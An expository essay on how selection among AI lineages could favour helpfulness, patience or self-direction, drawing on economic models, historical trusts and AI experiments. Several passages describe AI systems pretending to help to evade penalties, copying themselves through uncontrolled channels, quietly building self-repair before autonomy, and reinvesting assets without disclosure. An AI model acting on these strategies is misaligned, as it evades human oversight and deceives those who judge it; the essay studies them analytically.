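A system that adopts long-term goals after its release still needs electricity, chips and somebody to restart it when it fails. People can refuse to restart it, so they have some control over which systems multiply, whatever goals those systems have. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) worked out when such dependence would lead selection to favour AI systems that help people. They found that it would do so only if people direct their support to the systems that have helped them.

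### Helping people as insurance

Each individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A cycle of training and deployment lasts from three months to a year. In each cycle, an *aligned* instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health or infrastructure upkeep, while a *self-directed* instance spends all its earnings on making more instances. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

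In a normal cycle, helping only reduces the number of copies an instance leaves. With probability p per cycle, a shared failure occurs, such as a software flaw, a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Instances that share weights and infrastructure fail together, and afterwards they leave copies only if something restores them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward help. An instance that people restore leaves h_H copies, and the lineage's own repair systems add h_A copies for every instance.

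Suppose first that people never make mistakes and that lineages cannot restore themselves. A lineage in which no instance helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives, but gives up a fraction c of its copies in every normal cycle. Apart from terms that do not depend on f, a lineage's long-run growth rate is

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf),

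which is highest at f = p/c. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10%, the fastest-growing lineage has 20% of its instances helping. It gives up 2% of its copies in a normal cycle in exchange for surviving the bad ones, and it gains about 5% a cycle on a lineage in which every instance helps. Helping is a form of insurance, and the calculation is the one Kelly made for a gambler who has to keep something back.

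If people restored all instances alike, lineages that never helped would recover as well as those that did. Selection would then eliminate helping, even if it had made people richer and better at repairing AI systems, because every lineage would share that benefit. People can also pay for help in normal times. If they offer a reward worth a fraction B of an instance's normal earnings, with the same accuracy s, selection favours helping by every instance once (2s − 1)B reaches the cost c. With a cost of 10% and an accuracy of 90%, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

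### How accurate people must be

Without such rewards, the share of helping instances that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. People's mistakes lower the share through 1 − s, because self-directed instances get some restoration free. The lineage's own repair systems lower it through h_A/h_H, because they replace restoration that it would otherwise have to earn. Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some helping only if people's accuracy is above

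s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

and only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity, is below

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

With failures in 2% of cycles and a cost of 10%, helping persists only if people are at least 85.5% accurate, even when lineages cannot restore themselves. If people never make mistakes, helping still disappears once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity to restore it.

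| People's accuracy | Lineage's own capacity, relative to people's | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% | none |
| 100% | 21% | none |

These figures assume that instances of one lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. But copies of one model may all behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours helping by either every instance or none, and that the conditions for helping become much stricter. With the same numbers, full helping survives only if the lineage's own capacity is below about 0.6% of people's, or if people's accuracy is above 99.4% when the lineage has no capacity of its own.

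Nobody knows how often such failures would happen or what helping would cost. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no normal-time rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured some helping in about 8% of the combinations, and enough helping to keep the human population from declining in 2.4%. Adding a normal-time reward worth a fifth of an instance's earnings raised the 2.4% to 36%. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, but the comparison suggests that steady payment would favour helping more than rescue after disasters would.

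### How the incentive decays

A lineage can spend its earnings on its own repair systems instead of on helping people. In the numerical case, with perfect accuracy, a lineage that spends 1% of its earnings on helping has a tenth of its instances helping, and gets a tenth of the recovery that people could provide. If spending the same 1% on self-repair yields more recovery than this, the fastest-growing lineage stops helping altogether. The switch is abrupt because, past that point, every unit of spending on helping would be better spent on self-repair.

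Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount each time, a larger AI population means less for each instance. A lineage whose own capacity starts at 2% of people's passes the 20% limit once the population has grown just over tenfold. The loss is permanent if AI systems can keep multiplying without people. This dilution applies to scarce resources such as chips and engineers' time, but not to a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

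People may also stop rewarding help accurately. Checking what AI systems do takes effort, but everyone enjoys the resulting services. Lo and Zhao treat accuracy as an inherited trait and find that if the benefits are fully shared, people who don't check leave more descendants until nobody checks. If careful people keep part of the benefit, checking can sustain itself, but only above a critical number of participants. In the numerical example, if careful people never err and the rest choose at random, at least 71% of people must be careful before selection favours any helping.

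Of these three mechanisms, free-riding is the least convincing as a forecast. Natural selection among people takes many generations of 25 to 30 years each, and a government can hire tax-funded inspectors. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result. Autonomy and dilution are harder to prevent by law, since both follow from AI systems becoming more capable and more numerous.

Complete dependence on people protects them even when it produces little help. In the model, self-directed instances slow human population growth, and the harm increases as AI becomes more numerous. If lineages cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so the next failures reduce AI numbers and people recover before they die out. If lineages can restore themselves enough, this protection disappears, and the chance timing of failures can decide the outcome. In 1,000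 simulations that differed only in that timing, helping reached the level that secures human growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs.

### Why harsh penalties can reward pretence

People could limit the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed, instead of waiting for failures. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited strategies under such a penalty, leaving out shared failures. A lineage can stay self-directed and accept the penalty, help, pretend to help, or escape by copying itself through channels that people do not control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each strategy's growth per cycle relative to a self-directed lineage that nobody penalises.

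| Strategy | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Helping | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Pretending | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escaping | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed systems do better even after being penalised. Above it, honest helpers lose so much to mistaken penalties that pretenders, which never fail the test, overtake them. More accurate judgement would remove the upper limit, since at an error rate of 5% helping beats pretending under even the harshest penalty. But no penalty works if pretending takes less effort than helping, as it probably would for many tasks.

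Good behaviour may also fade after people give up control. If people then treat all lineages alike, and helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per cycle, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to a self-directed one, falls to about 8% of what it was after 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still partly reward help. In simulations that began with strong control, an average of at least 87% of instances still helped during the first human generation after control weakened, so observers in that generation could easily conclude that the problem was solved. Yet selection was pushing the share towards values between 20% and 48%.

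### What a patient system would do

No instance in Lo and Zhao's model has a discount rate or makes plans, so the results do not show that selection favours or disfavours patience. The claims below about patient goals are inferences from the incentives in the model.

An AI system that planned only for the current cycle would usually not help people as insurance against a failure. Helping would mean a certain loss of 10%, while the chance of a failure is only 2%, so the system would gain on average only if an instance that people restored left about five times as many copies as one in a normal cycle. A patient system would have a reason to help, because a failure is almost certain over hundreds of cycles. It would still refuse if its goals were linear in resources and it saw no ceiling on growth, for the same reason that such an agent stakes everything on each bet. A system that liked helping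 people would do as well as the patient one without planning.

These systems would behave differently once a lineage could restore itself. The patient one helped in order to survive, so it would stop immediately. The one that liked helping would continue, giving up about 2% of its growth per cycle. At that rate, lineages that had stopped helping would take about 230 cycles to grow from 1% to half of the population, which is nearly 80 years at four months a cycle. Selection against helping is slow in this case, but if most systems were already patient when they became able to restore themselves, people could lose their help without a gradual decline to warn them.

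A patient system could also prepare for that moment by quietly building its own repair systems early. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection in this way or try to influence the institutions that judge them, but their model does not include such strategies.

### Task performance against rules of conduct

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies similar mathematics to agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule. In each generation people reward one of the two choices, and their verdict is the same for every copy in a lineage. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others leave no descendants. If people reward the task in 80% of generations, a lineage that always does the task dies out after five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies do the task and 20%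 follow the rule, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always did the task.

The result depends on how often a single verdict applies to all copies. If this happens in only half of the generations, and people judge each copy separately in the rest, the best share of copies doing the task rises to 88%. If people always judged each copy separately, a lineage that ignored the rule would do best.

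A test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours lineages that always do the task, even when that means breaking a rule. These lineages disappear in the first generation in which people reward following the rule. Agents that learn from experience can adapt to people, but they can also unlearn what people taught them. Suppose an agent has met a situation 1,000 times among people who never rewarded breaking the rule. After 1,000 exposures to task-only training, half its copies break the rule. But an evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure is more likely than not to see a violation within 37 exposures, and one who checks 100 copies each time, within about 4. If an agent gives its latest experience a weight of 10% and gradually forgets the rest, 7 exposures are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people had trained it.

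Patience might matter most for agents that trade tasks off against rules at a fixed rate. Brennan and colleagues show that such an agent breaks almost any rule if the task is valuable enough, including rules that people never want broken. An agent that counts the benefits of its task over centuries will often find them large. An outright prohibition avoids this problem, and later training cannot undo the prohibition, but the agent then has no way to learn that the rule was wrong.

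### Breeding compared with wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, and they define domestication as human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems meet the criterion. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. A domesticated system may still be dangerous, since armies could select AI systems for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

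They add that companies borrow ideas from their rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, so AI lineages are more tangled than biological ones. This weakens the case that selection favours patience in particular. If a developer copies the methods behind a successful patient system but trains its own model towards different goals, the ability spreads without the patience.

Lo and Zhao's results support the claim that people can breed for helpfulness even in a competitive population, as long as they judge it accurately. Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that modern AI is opaque by arguing that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genes, though some of their potatoes were poisonous. But those breeders could observe the trait they were selecting, which developers may be unable to do, and in Lo and Zhao's model, errors in judging helpfulness make selection for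 it fail.

A clever system might also fake tameness. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so selection cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, they argue, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers reacting. The penalty example partly supports them. Pretenders in that example need no selfish intention, but even under the 90% penalty their numbers grow only about 4% per cycle relative to honest helpers. They would take about 120 cycles to go from 1% of the population to half, which would give developers decades to improve their tests. The answer is weaker for a patient system that arises by accident in training, since it would not need selection to make it deceptive. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as dangerous but not Darwinian.

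Domestication ends if AI systems begin to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. Even then, they doubt that evolution would be blind, because highly intelligent systems could plan their own successors.

### Agreements that would end selection

A system that plans its own successors can control what happens within its lineage. Rival lineages would still compete, and the faster-growing ones would take over, unless they agreed to stop competing. AI systems might find binding agreements easier to make than people do, because they might be able to inspect one another's code, or to build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own and hand control to it.

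In the replicator equation, patient systems' share of resources changes only while their growth rate differs from that of the other systems. An agreement that fixed every lineage's share, and bound its successors, would make growth rates equal and preserve the mix of goals at the time. If patient systems started with 1% of resources and grew 4 percentage points a year faster than the rest, an agreement after 10 years would leave them with 1.5%, and one after 50 years with 7%. An early agreement would also preserve any concern for people that later competition might have removed.

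Such an agreement would have to cover everyone, or its members would have to be able to stop outsiders from growing. It could also harm people who had no part in it. Lineages that promised to restore one another after failures would no longer need people to do so. In Lo and Zhao's numerical case, the incentive to help people would vanish if this mutual aid exceeded about a fifth of what people could offer.

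The terms of an agreement matter as much as its date. A system with a discount rate of 50% values resources 30 years away at about five millionths of the same resources now, while a system with a rate of 1% values them at about 74%. Both would gain if the short-horizon system sold its future share for a little more to spend today. In Bewley's economy, households that could borrow freely against their future wages lost everything in the same way. An agreement that guaranteed every lineage a permanent but sellable share could therefore let patient systems acquire the resources of the distant future much sooner than they would through competition.

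## Evidence from human savers, trusts and institutions

People have competed for wealth and descendants for thousands of years, so if patience reliably wins, there should be signs of it by now. Patient people are somewhat richer than impatient ones. In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up owning everything, but no real family or institution has come close. Two famous attempts to save across generations ended with far less money than compound interest calculations had projected.

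### Patient people in Denmark

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) compared people's patience in an experiment with their wealth in government records. They invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven, and 3,620 completed the experiment. In a typical task, a participant had ten blocks of points, each worth about $4, and could take each block after 8 weeks or receive 5% to 25% more for it after 16 weeks. The patience score was the average share of blocks a participant postponed in five such tasks.

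Epper and colleagues found that, from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked six or seven percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. The difference in wealth between the lowest and highest possible patience scores was 11.4 percentiles, or about 215,000 kroner, roughly half the median person's wealth. Patient people also tend to stay longer in education and earn more, but 8.5 percentiles of the difference remained after Epper and colleagues allowed for 70 such factors, including income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitude to risk. They take this as a sign that patient people are richer partly because they save more.

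Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did and about half as well as parents' wealth, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. Among people with less than a month's income in liquid assets, patience and wealth were unrelated, probably because the impatient among them had no savings left to spend and could not borrow more.

Wealth might also make people patient, since someone with savings can more easily wait eight weeks. To test this, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey in which 2,548 young people said whether they would prefer a job with an average salary from the start or one that paid little at first and much more later. About three decades later, those who chose the longest wait ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth than those who chose the average salary. The gap shrank to 3.2 percentiles after allowing for education, income and wealth in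 1983, though patience may have affected all three.

These gaps are tiny compared with what the saving models would predict. The same choices imply average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year. Under the logarithmic formula, if two people lived on their assets alone and their discount rates differed by 40 percentage points, the more patient one would be about 3,000 times as rich as the other after 20 years. Wages and limits on borrowing explain some of the discrepancy. But people probably do not manage their life savings by the rates they reveal when choosing between small payments a few weeks apart. Epper and colleagues accept that such experiments give rates that are too high, and use them only to rank people by patience. The study therefore supports the claim that patient people accumulate more, but it cannot show how fast selection would work.

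### Patient countries

The relationship is much stronger between countries. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents chose between a payment today and a larger one in a year, with the later payment adjusted after each answer to find the point where they would switch. Average patience accounted for about 40% of the variation between countries in the logarithm of income per person.

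Sunde and colleagues find that patience is more strongly associated with income between countries than within them. An increase of one standard deviation in patience goes with an income about 5.6 times as high between countries, but only 19% higher between regions within a country and 5% higher between individuals within a country. Individual patience is harder to measure accurately, which lowers the last figure, but they show that measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In their model, a patient population builds up more capital and education, which makes everyone there more productive, including impatient people.

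If that explanation is right, patience benefits a person's neighbours more than it benefits the person. A trait that makes everyone in a country richer does not increase the share of wealth held by those who have it, so selection within the country would not favour it. Selection could still favour patient countries over impatient ones, but a rich country does not necessarily grow faster than its rivals, in wealth or in population. Similarly, if a patient AI lineage spent ten years on research that its rivals could copy, the research would do little to increase its share of resources.

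Sunde and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. The relationship remained strong after they allowed for inflation, interest rates, life expectancy and the quality of institutions, but people may still learn from hardship not to wait. *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices* (2025) describes a farming game in which players choose between rice and apples, which they can harvest every round, and teak, which takes six rounds to mature. According to *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity* (2025), 19 players who faced no unexpected losses gradually moved from rice and apples to teak, although only the chance that a plan would be ruined had changed and their inherited patience had not.

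### Whether history has made people more patient

For selection to have occurred, patient people must have left more descendants, or larger fortunes, to heirs who were also patient. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, propose that farming had this effect. In their model, a family can live by hunting and simple cultivation, which yields R₀ in each of two periods, or it can plant crops, which leaves only 1 unit in the first period but yields R₁ in the second. A family plants if its discount factor β satisfies

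β > ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀).

If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 8, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. Parents pay for children out of their second-period income, so families that plant have four times as many children as families that don't. If they start as 1% of the population, they become a majority after four generations. But selection does not favour a family with a discount factor of 0.9 over one with 0.6, because both plant and have the same number of children. In the basic model, patience rises further only because successful farmers learn to wait and teach their children to do the same. Selection would keep favouring greater patience only if there were further investments that required it.

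To test the theory, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories the best available crop could have produced in each part of the world, and compared these estimates with an index of long-term orientation from 0 to 100. Across 87 countries, the index was 7 to 10 points higher for each standard deviation increase in potential yield. The difference rose to 13 points when they used yields from the places where a population's ancestors had lived, which suggests that migrants carried the attitude with them.

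Patient people might instead have moved to fertile land. Galor and Özak therefore examined the exchange of crops between the Old World and the Americas after 1500, which raised potential yields much more in some places than in others. Larger increases also went with a more long-term orientation, even after allowing for later migration between countries. This is good evidence that profitable farming affected attitudes, but it does not separate selection from learning, and Galor and Özak credit both. Crop growing time, which averaged 134 days, had no clear effect. Waiting a few months for a harvest is also very different from caring about the next century.

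Stefanski and Trew (2023) argue in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* that people became more patient because patient parents had more children, who inherited their patience. Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates fell from around 11% or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2% or 3% today. Economic growth was close to zero until about 1800, so by the saving condition in Ramsey's theory, the interest rate until then should have roughly equalled people's discount rate. Stefanski and Trew fitted a model to the present spread of patience and found that selection could account for most of the fall in interest rates.

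The numbers are plausible. For patient families to grow from 10% to 90% of all families in 700 years, they would need about a fifth more surviving children than other families in each 30-year generation, and more if children only partly resembled their parents. But nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew infer it from interest rates, after rejecting changes in risk and life expectancy as explanations. Their evidence that patient people have more children comes from modern Germany, Bangladesh and India, and they acknowledge that there is little other research on this. If they are right, selection has favoured patience among people, but it has taken centuries and left large differences between individuals.

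### Hanson's puzzle

Organisations can outlive their members, so they should have gained even more from patience. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why so few have bought influence over the future by reinvesting, given that financial returns have long exceeded economic growth. If an organisation starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and its holdings grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it owns half after about 460 years. With fourteenth-century interest rates and almost no growth, it would have needed less than 140 years, and many churches and universities are older than that.

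Part of the answer must be that nobody could earn the quoted interest rate for so long. Borrowers defaulted, wars destroyed property and rulers seized it. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries until Henry VIII's government confiscated it between 1536 and 1540. Returns would also have fallen as one saver's capital grew large relative to the economy, as they do in Becker's model.

Hanson suggests three explanations. The first is that genes still control culture, so organisations discount the future much as Rogers's parents do. The second is that people reason so badly about the distant future that organisations learned neither to trust their plans nor to leave them in charge of wealth they could steal. On this account, organisations invested instead in converts, fertility, prestige and war, because those gains are harder to embezzle or mismanage. The third, which he favours, is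 that cultures are still learning to act for the long term.

Hanson cites projects that cost more than a billion dollars each, and together absorb 8% of world production, as evidence of bad planning. They usually run late and over budget, and most cost more than they are worth. That is a reason to distrust very large projects, but it doesn't explain why so few organisations buy a broad range of assets and reinvest the income, which requires little foresight.

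Genetic discounting would affect AI systems only through the people who own them and decide how much to withdraw. Theft by agents could matter more. A lineage that relied on human bankers and lawyers would face the same risks as any absentee owner. Its own copies would be more trustworthy if they all wanted the same outcome, such as more paperclips, but a copy that wanted resources for itself would have as much reason to steal from the others as a human employee does. Slow learning would also remain a problem in some areas, since running software faster does not shorten the time needed to learn whether a fifty-year plan works. But a lineage could learn to reinvest safely from monthly results.

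### Peter Thellusson's will

In 1797 Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, tried to do what Hanson finds so rare. According to English Heritage's research on his family's links with slavery and the colonies, he had lent money in Grenada, and his executors held land there and in England. He left about 600,000 pounds, besides land, to accumulate until the last of his sons and grandsons who were alive or already conceived at his death had died, and then to go to his eldest male descendants. The last of those sons and grandsons died in 1856. At 5% a year, 600,000 pounds would have grown to almost 11 million in those 59 years, and some people had expected up to 32 million.

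By the usual account, the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left. His family sued to overturn the will, and a second suit was filed in the Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, to have it carried out. The courts upheld the will, but legal disputes continued for about sixty years, until the House of Lords decided in 1859 who the heirs were. Legal costs and poor management consumed most of what the fortune should have earned. Thellusson's own patience no longer helped, because trustees, lawyers and judges controlled the money and had little to gain from making it grow.

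Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, three years after Thellusson's death. The Act left his will alone, but it limited how long new trusts could accumulate income, for example to the founder's lifetime, the 21 years after the founder's death or a beneficiary's childhood. At 5% a year, money almost triples in 21 years, but it would have multiplied almost eighteenfold in the 59 years that Thellusson's trust lasted.

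A saver who announces a plan to own a large part of the country gives everyone else a reason to change the law while they still can. Thellusson had to reveal his plan because it was in his will, and people had to read the will to carry it out. A living owner, or an AI system that controls its own assets, could reinvest for decades without telling anyone that it meant to continue.

### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

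Benjamin Franklin's plan was smaller and met less resistance. When he died in 1790, he left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% interest to young married craftsmen setting up in business. He calculated that each fund would hold 131,000 pounds after a century. The city would then spend 100,000 pounds on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which the fund would hold 4,061,000 pounds, or about 18 million dollars at the exchange rate of his day.

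In 1990 the Boston fund held almost 5 million dollars and the Philadelphia fund about 2 million. Assuming each city withdrew the share Franklin had planned at the halfway point, the Boston fund grew by about 4.3% a year and the Philadelphia fund by about 3.8%. Franklin's target was about 5%. Over two centuries, the shortfalls of 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points a year cost Boston almost three-quarters of the expected sum and Philadelphia almost nine-tenths. A 1% annual management fee would reduce a fund by a similar proportion over the same period.

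Some of the shortfall came from changes Franklin could not have foreseen. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young craftsmen wanted his loans, and some borrowers did not repay. Boston's managers placed much of their money with a life insurance company, while Philadelphia's managers later lent theirs as mortgages. Franklin's descendants sued for the money after the first century and lost. Both cities maintained the funds for 200 years, so institutions can carry out a dead person's instructions for a long time when the sums are modest and the public expects to benefit.

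Even so, Franklin's money did not grow faster than the American economy. By the usual estimates, annual output rose from about $200 million in 1790 to about $6 trillion in 1990, or 5.3% a year before adjusting for inflation. Even a fund that earned exactly 5% and spent nothing would have shrunk relative to the economy. Hanson's observation that returns exceed growth holds for rich countries on average, but this fund reinvested in a country whose population and territory were expanding quickly.

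### Laws that make savers spend

American private foundations face a more direct limit, because they must distribute 5% of their investment assets each year. Congress first set a minimum in 1969. The tax on any shortfall is now 30%, and it rises to 100% if the foundation still fails to distribute the money. Grants and the reasonable costs of charitable work count towards the minimum.

Suppose a foundation earns 5% a year after inflation in an economy that grows by 2%. If it distributes 5%, it keeps its purchasing power, but its share of the economy halves in about 35 years. If it could distribute only 1%, its share would double in the same time. At ordinary rates of return, then, the 5% payout rule is enough to stop a foundation from increasing its share of the economy, however patient its trustees are.

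The rule does not apply to families, companies or universities, so a saver can avoid it by choosing another legal form. Lawmakers have also relaxed older limits. In 2009 Parliament removed the restriction on accumulating income for most new private trusts in England and Wales, although charities still face a 21-year limit. A private trust there can now last 125 years, long enough to multiply its founder's money about 445 times at 5% a year. Many American states allow trusts to last for centuries or forever, partly because the states compete for trust business. An AI system that could hold property through a company or trust would probably look for the most permissive jurisdiction, as rich families already do.

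## Experiments on selection and time preference in AI systems

If selection made people more patient, it took centuries, but a population of small computer programs can go through hundreds of rounds of copying and replacement in a single training run. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran this kind of selection on learners built to ignore the future, and many of the learners came to give up immediate reward to get more later.

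### Learners built to ignore the future

In the main test, each learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At every step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the one before.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile for any learner with a discount factor above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so training counted only the present reward. As expected, learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

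They then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At fixed intervals, the procedure ranked the learners by their latest reward, replaced the bottom 20% with copies from the top 20%, and randomly changed every learner's learning rate. In large populations with frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated more than they defected. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to include an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent replacement lets the procedure copy that learner before its own training teaches it to defect.

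A second test gave similar results without a game. A program had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Programs trained alone guessed close to zero, while population-based training produced programs that made a larger error now, which allowed a smaller one later.

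### Where the cooperation came from

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. Its average reward is then (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Its own training pushes p down, because defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. But selection between learners pushes p up, because learners that cooperate more often also benefit more often from having cooperated on the previous step.

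Selection can maintain cooperation even when it acts after every step and uses only the latest reward. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners are all cooperating when one of them switches to defection. It scores 0.5 because its previous move was cooperative, so the selection procedure replaces a second learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy scores 0.5 for the same reason, but the original defector scores −0.5. One step later, neither defector still benefits from past cooperation, so both score −0.5, while the three remaining cooperators score 0. The procedure then starts replacing the defectors with cooperators.

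Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate possible causes of cooperation. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer training procedure that maximised total reward over one or more steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step, so a longer horizon in the outer procedure can be enough to produce it.

The other experiment used a single learner with no outer procedure, again with a discount factor of zero. The learner recorded the average reward for each move and usually chose the better one. It recorded most of its rewards for cooperating when it had also cooperated on the previous step, which made cooperation look better than it was. When Krueger and colleagues started the learner from a cooperative state with one low reward recorded for defecting, it went on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start,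 it always learned to defect. Far-sighted behaviour can therefore come from a statistical mistake, without selection or any weight on future rewards.

The player in the population-based test had only one adjustable number, which set its chance of defecting. It did not represent the future or have anything that could be called a goal. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce patient behaviour in systems whose training ignores the future, but no evidence that it produces patient motives. It also weakens the hope that short horizons will keep AI systems safe, because a developer who sets the discount factor to zero may still get a system that behaves patiently.

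Cooperation in this game brought its benefit after a single step, and the same procedure would favour slow investments much less. If learners were replaced at random, each would have a one-in-five chance of being replaced in every round. A benefit ten rounds away would then have only an 11% chance of reaching the learner that invested in it. By the biological rule that the discount rate equals growth plus mortality, the procedure has its own discount rate of about 22% per round.

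### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They gave each learner its own copy of the game and moved the learners round the copies at every step. A learner that cooperated therefore lowered its own score and raised the score of whichever rival arrived next. In both tests, the unwanted behaviour fell almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to about 20% of the time.

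Swapping leaves the learners and their training unchanged, but a learner that invests no longer receives the return. This remedy depends on the learners being rivals. If a developer rotated copies of one AI system among several accounts, and each copy left its account in better condition for the next, the lineage would keep the whole benefit and could still outgrow others.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender's task was to predict what readers would click, but it could also score well by making them more predictable. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. Krueger and colleagues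 found that, among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased these changes above 60% accuracy but reduced them below it. Swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed. They suggest that swapping does not suit this setting because, once the groups of readers have drifted apart, the best recommendations for one group are wrong for another.

These results are from 2020, and the learners were tiny by present standards. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent use of selection, chooses among coding agents by their benchmark scores. If every test starts afresh, an agent cannot benefit from what it did in an earlier test, so this kind of selection offers fewer opportunities for patient behaviour than Krueger's game. An agent could still help its descendants through the code it passes on, for example if that code made later improvements easier.

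### How developers tune the discount factor

Developers usually want reinforcement-learning systems to look further ahead, and have often adjusted the discount factor to achieve this. The discount factor reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay, so the time it covers depends on how quickly the system acts. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, chose about 7.5 actions a second. During training in 2018, its developers raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the delay at which a reward lost half its weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes. A game lasts around 45 minutes, and early decisions can determine who wins.

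Agent57, which DeepMind built in 2020 to play 57 Atari games, left the choice of discount factor partly to an algorithm. It trained a family of strategies with different discount factors and amounts of exploration, and a controller favoured the combinations that had recently scored best. In this limited sense, discount factors competed and the more successful ones were used more often. But which ones succeeded depended on the game. In the skiing game, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, so a strategy needs a long horizon to learn from it. A long horizon has no such advantage in games with quick rewards.

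A longer horizon of this kind still falls far short of a goal about the far future. Even at OpenAI Five's higher setting, a reward an hour away would count about 1/3,000 as much as an immediate one. Training also gave no weight to anything after the end of a game. A discount factor of exactly 1 would not change this, although it would make rewards in the last minute count as much as those in the first.

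A system's goal horizon can therefore be longer or shorter than the discount factor used in training implies. Krueger's learners had a discount factor of zero and still made moves that brought reward later. A system trained with a high discount factor may learn only to win long games. It might also acquire a goal that extends beyond them, as a schemer does, but one could not tell this from the discount factor.

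### What language models choose when asked

Researchers infer a language model's discount rate by asking it to choose between outcomes, because they cannot read the rate from its code. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to find how often the model preferred one to the other.

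They then assigned each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The model's chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

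Mazeika and colleagues also asked about time. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum later, its choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which a reward t years away has the weight

1/(1 + kt).

The constant k measures impatience. Unlike an ordinary discount rate, the curve reduces the weight by a smaller proportion with each further year.

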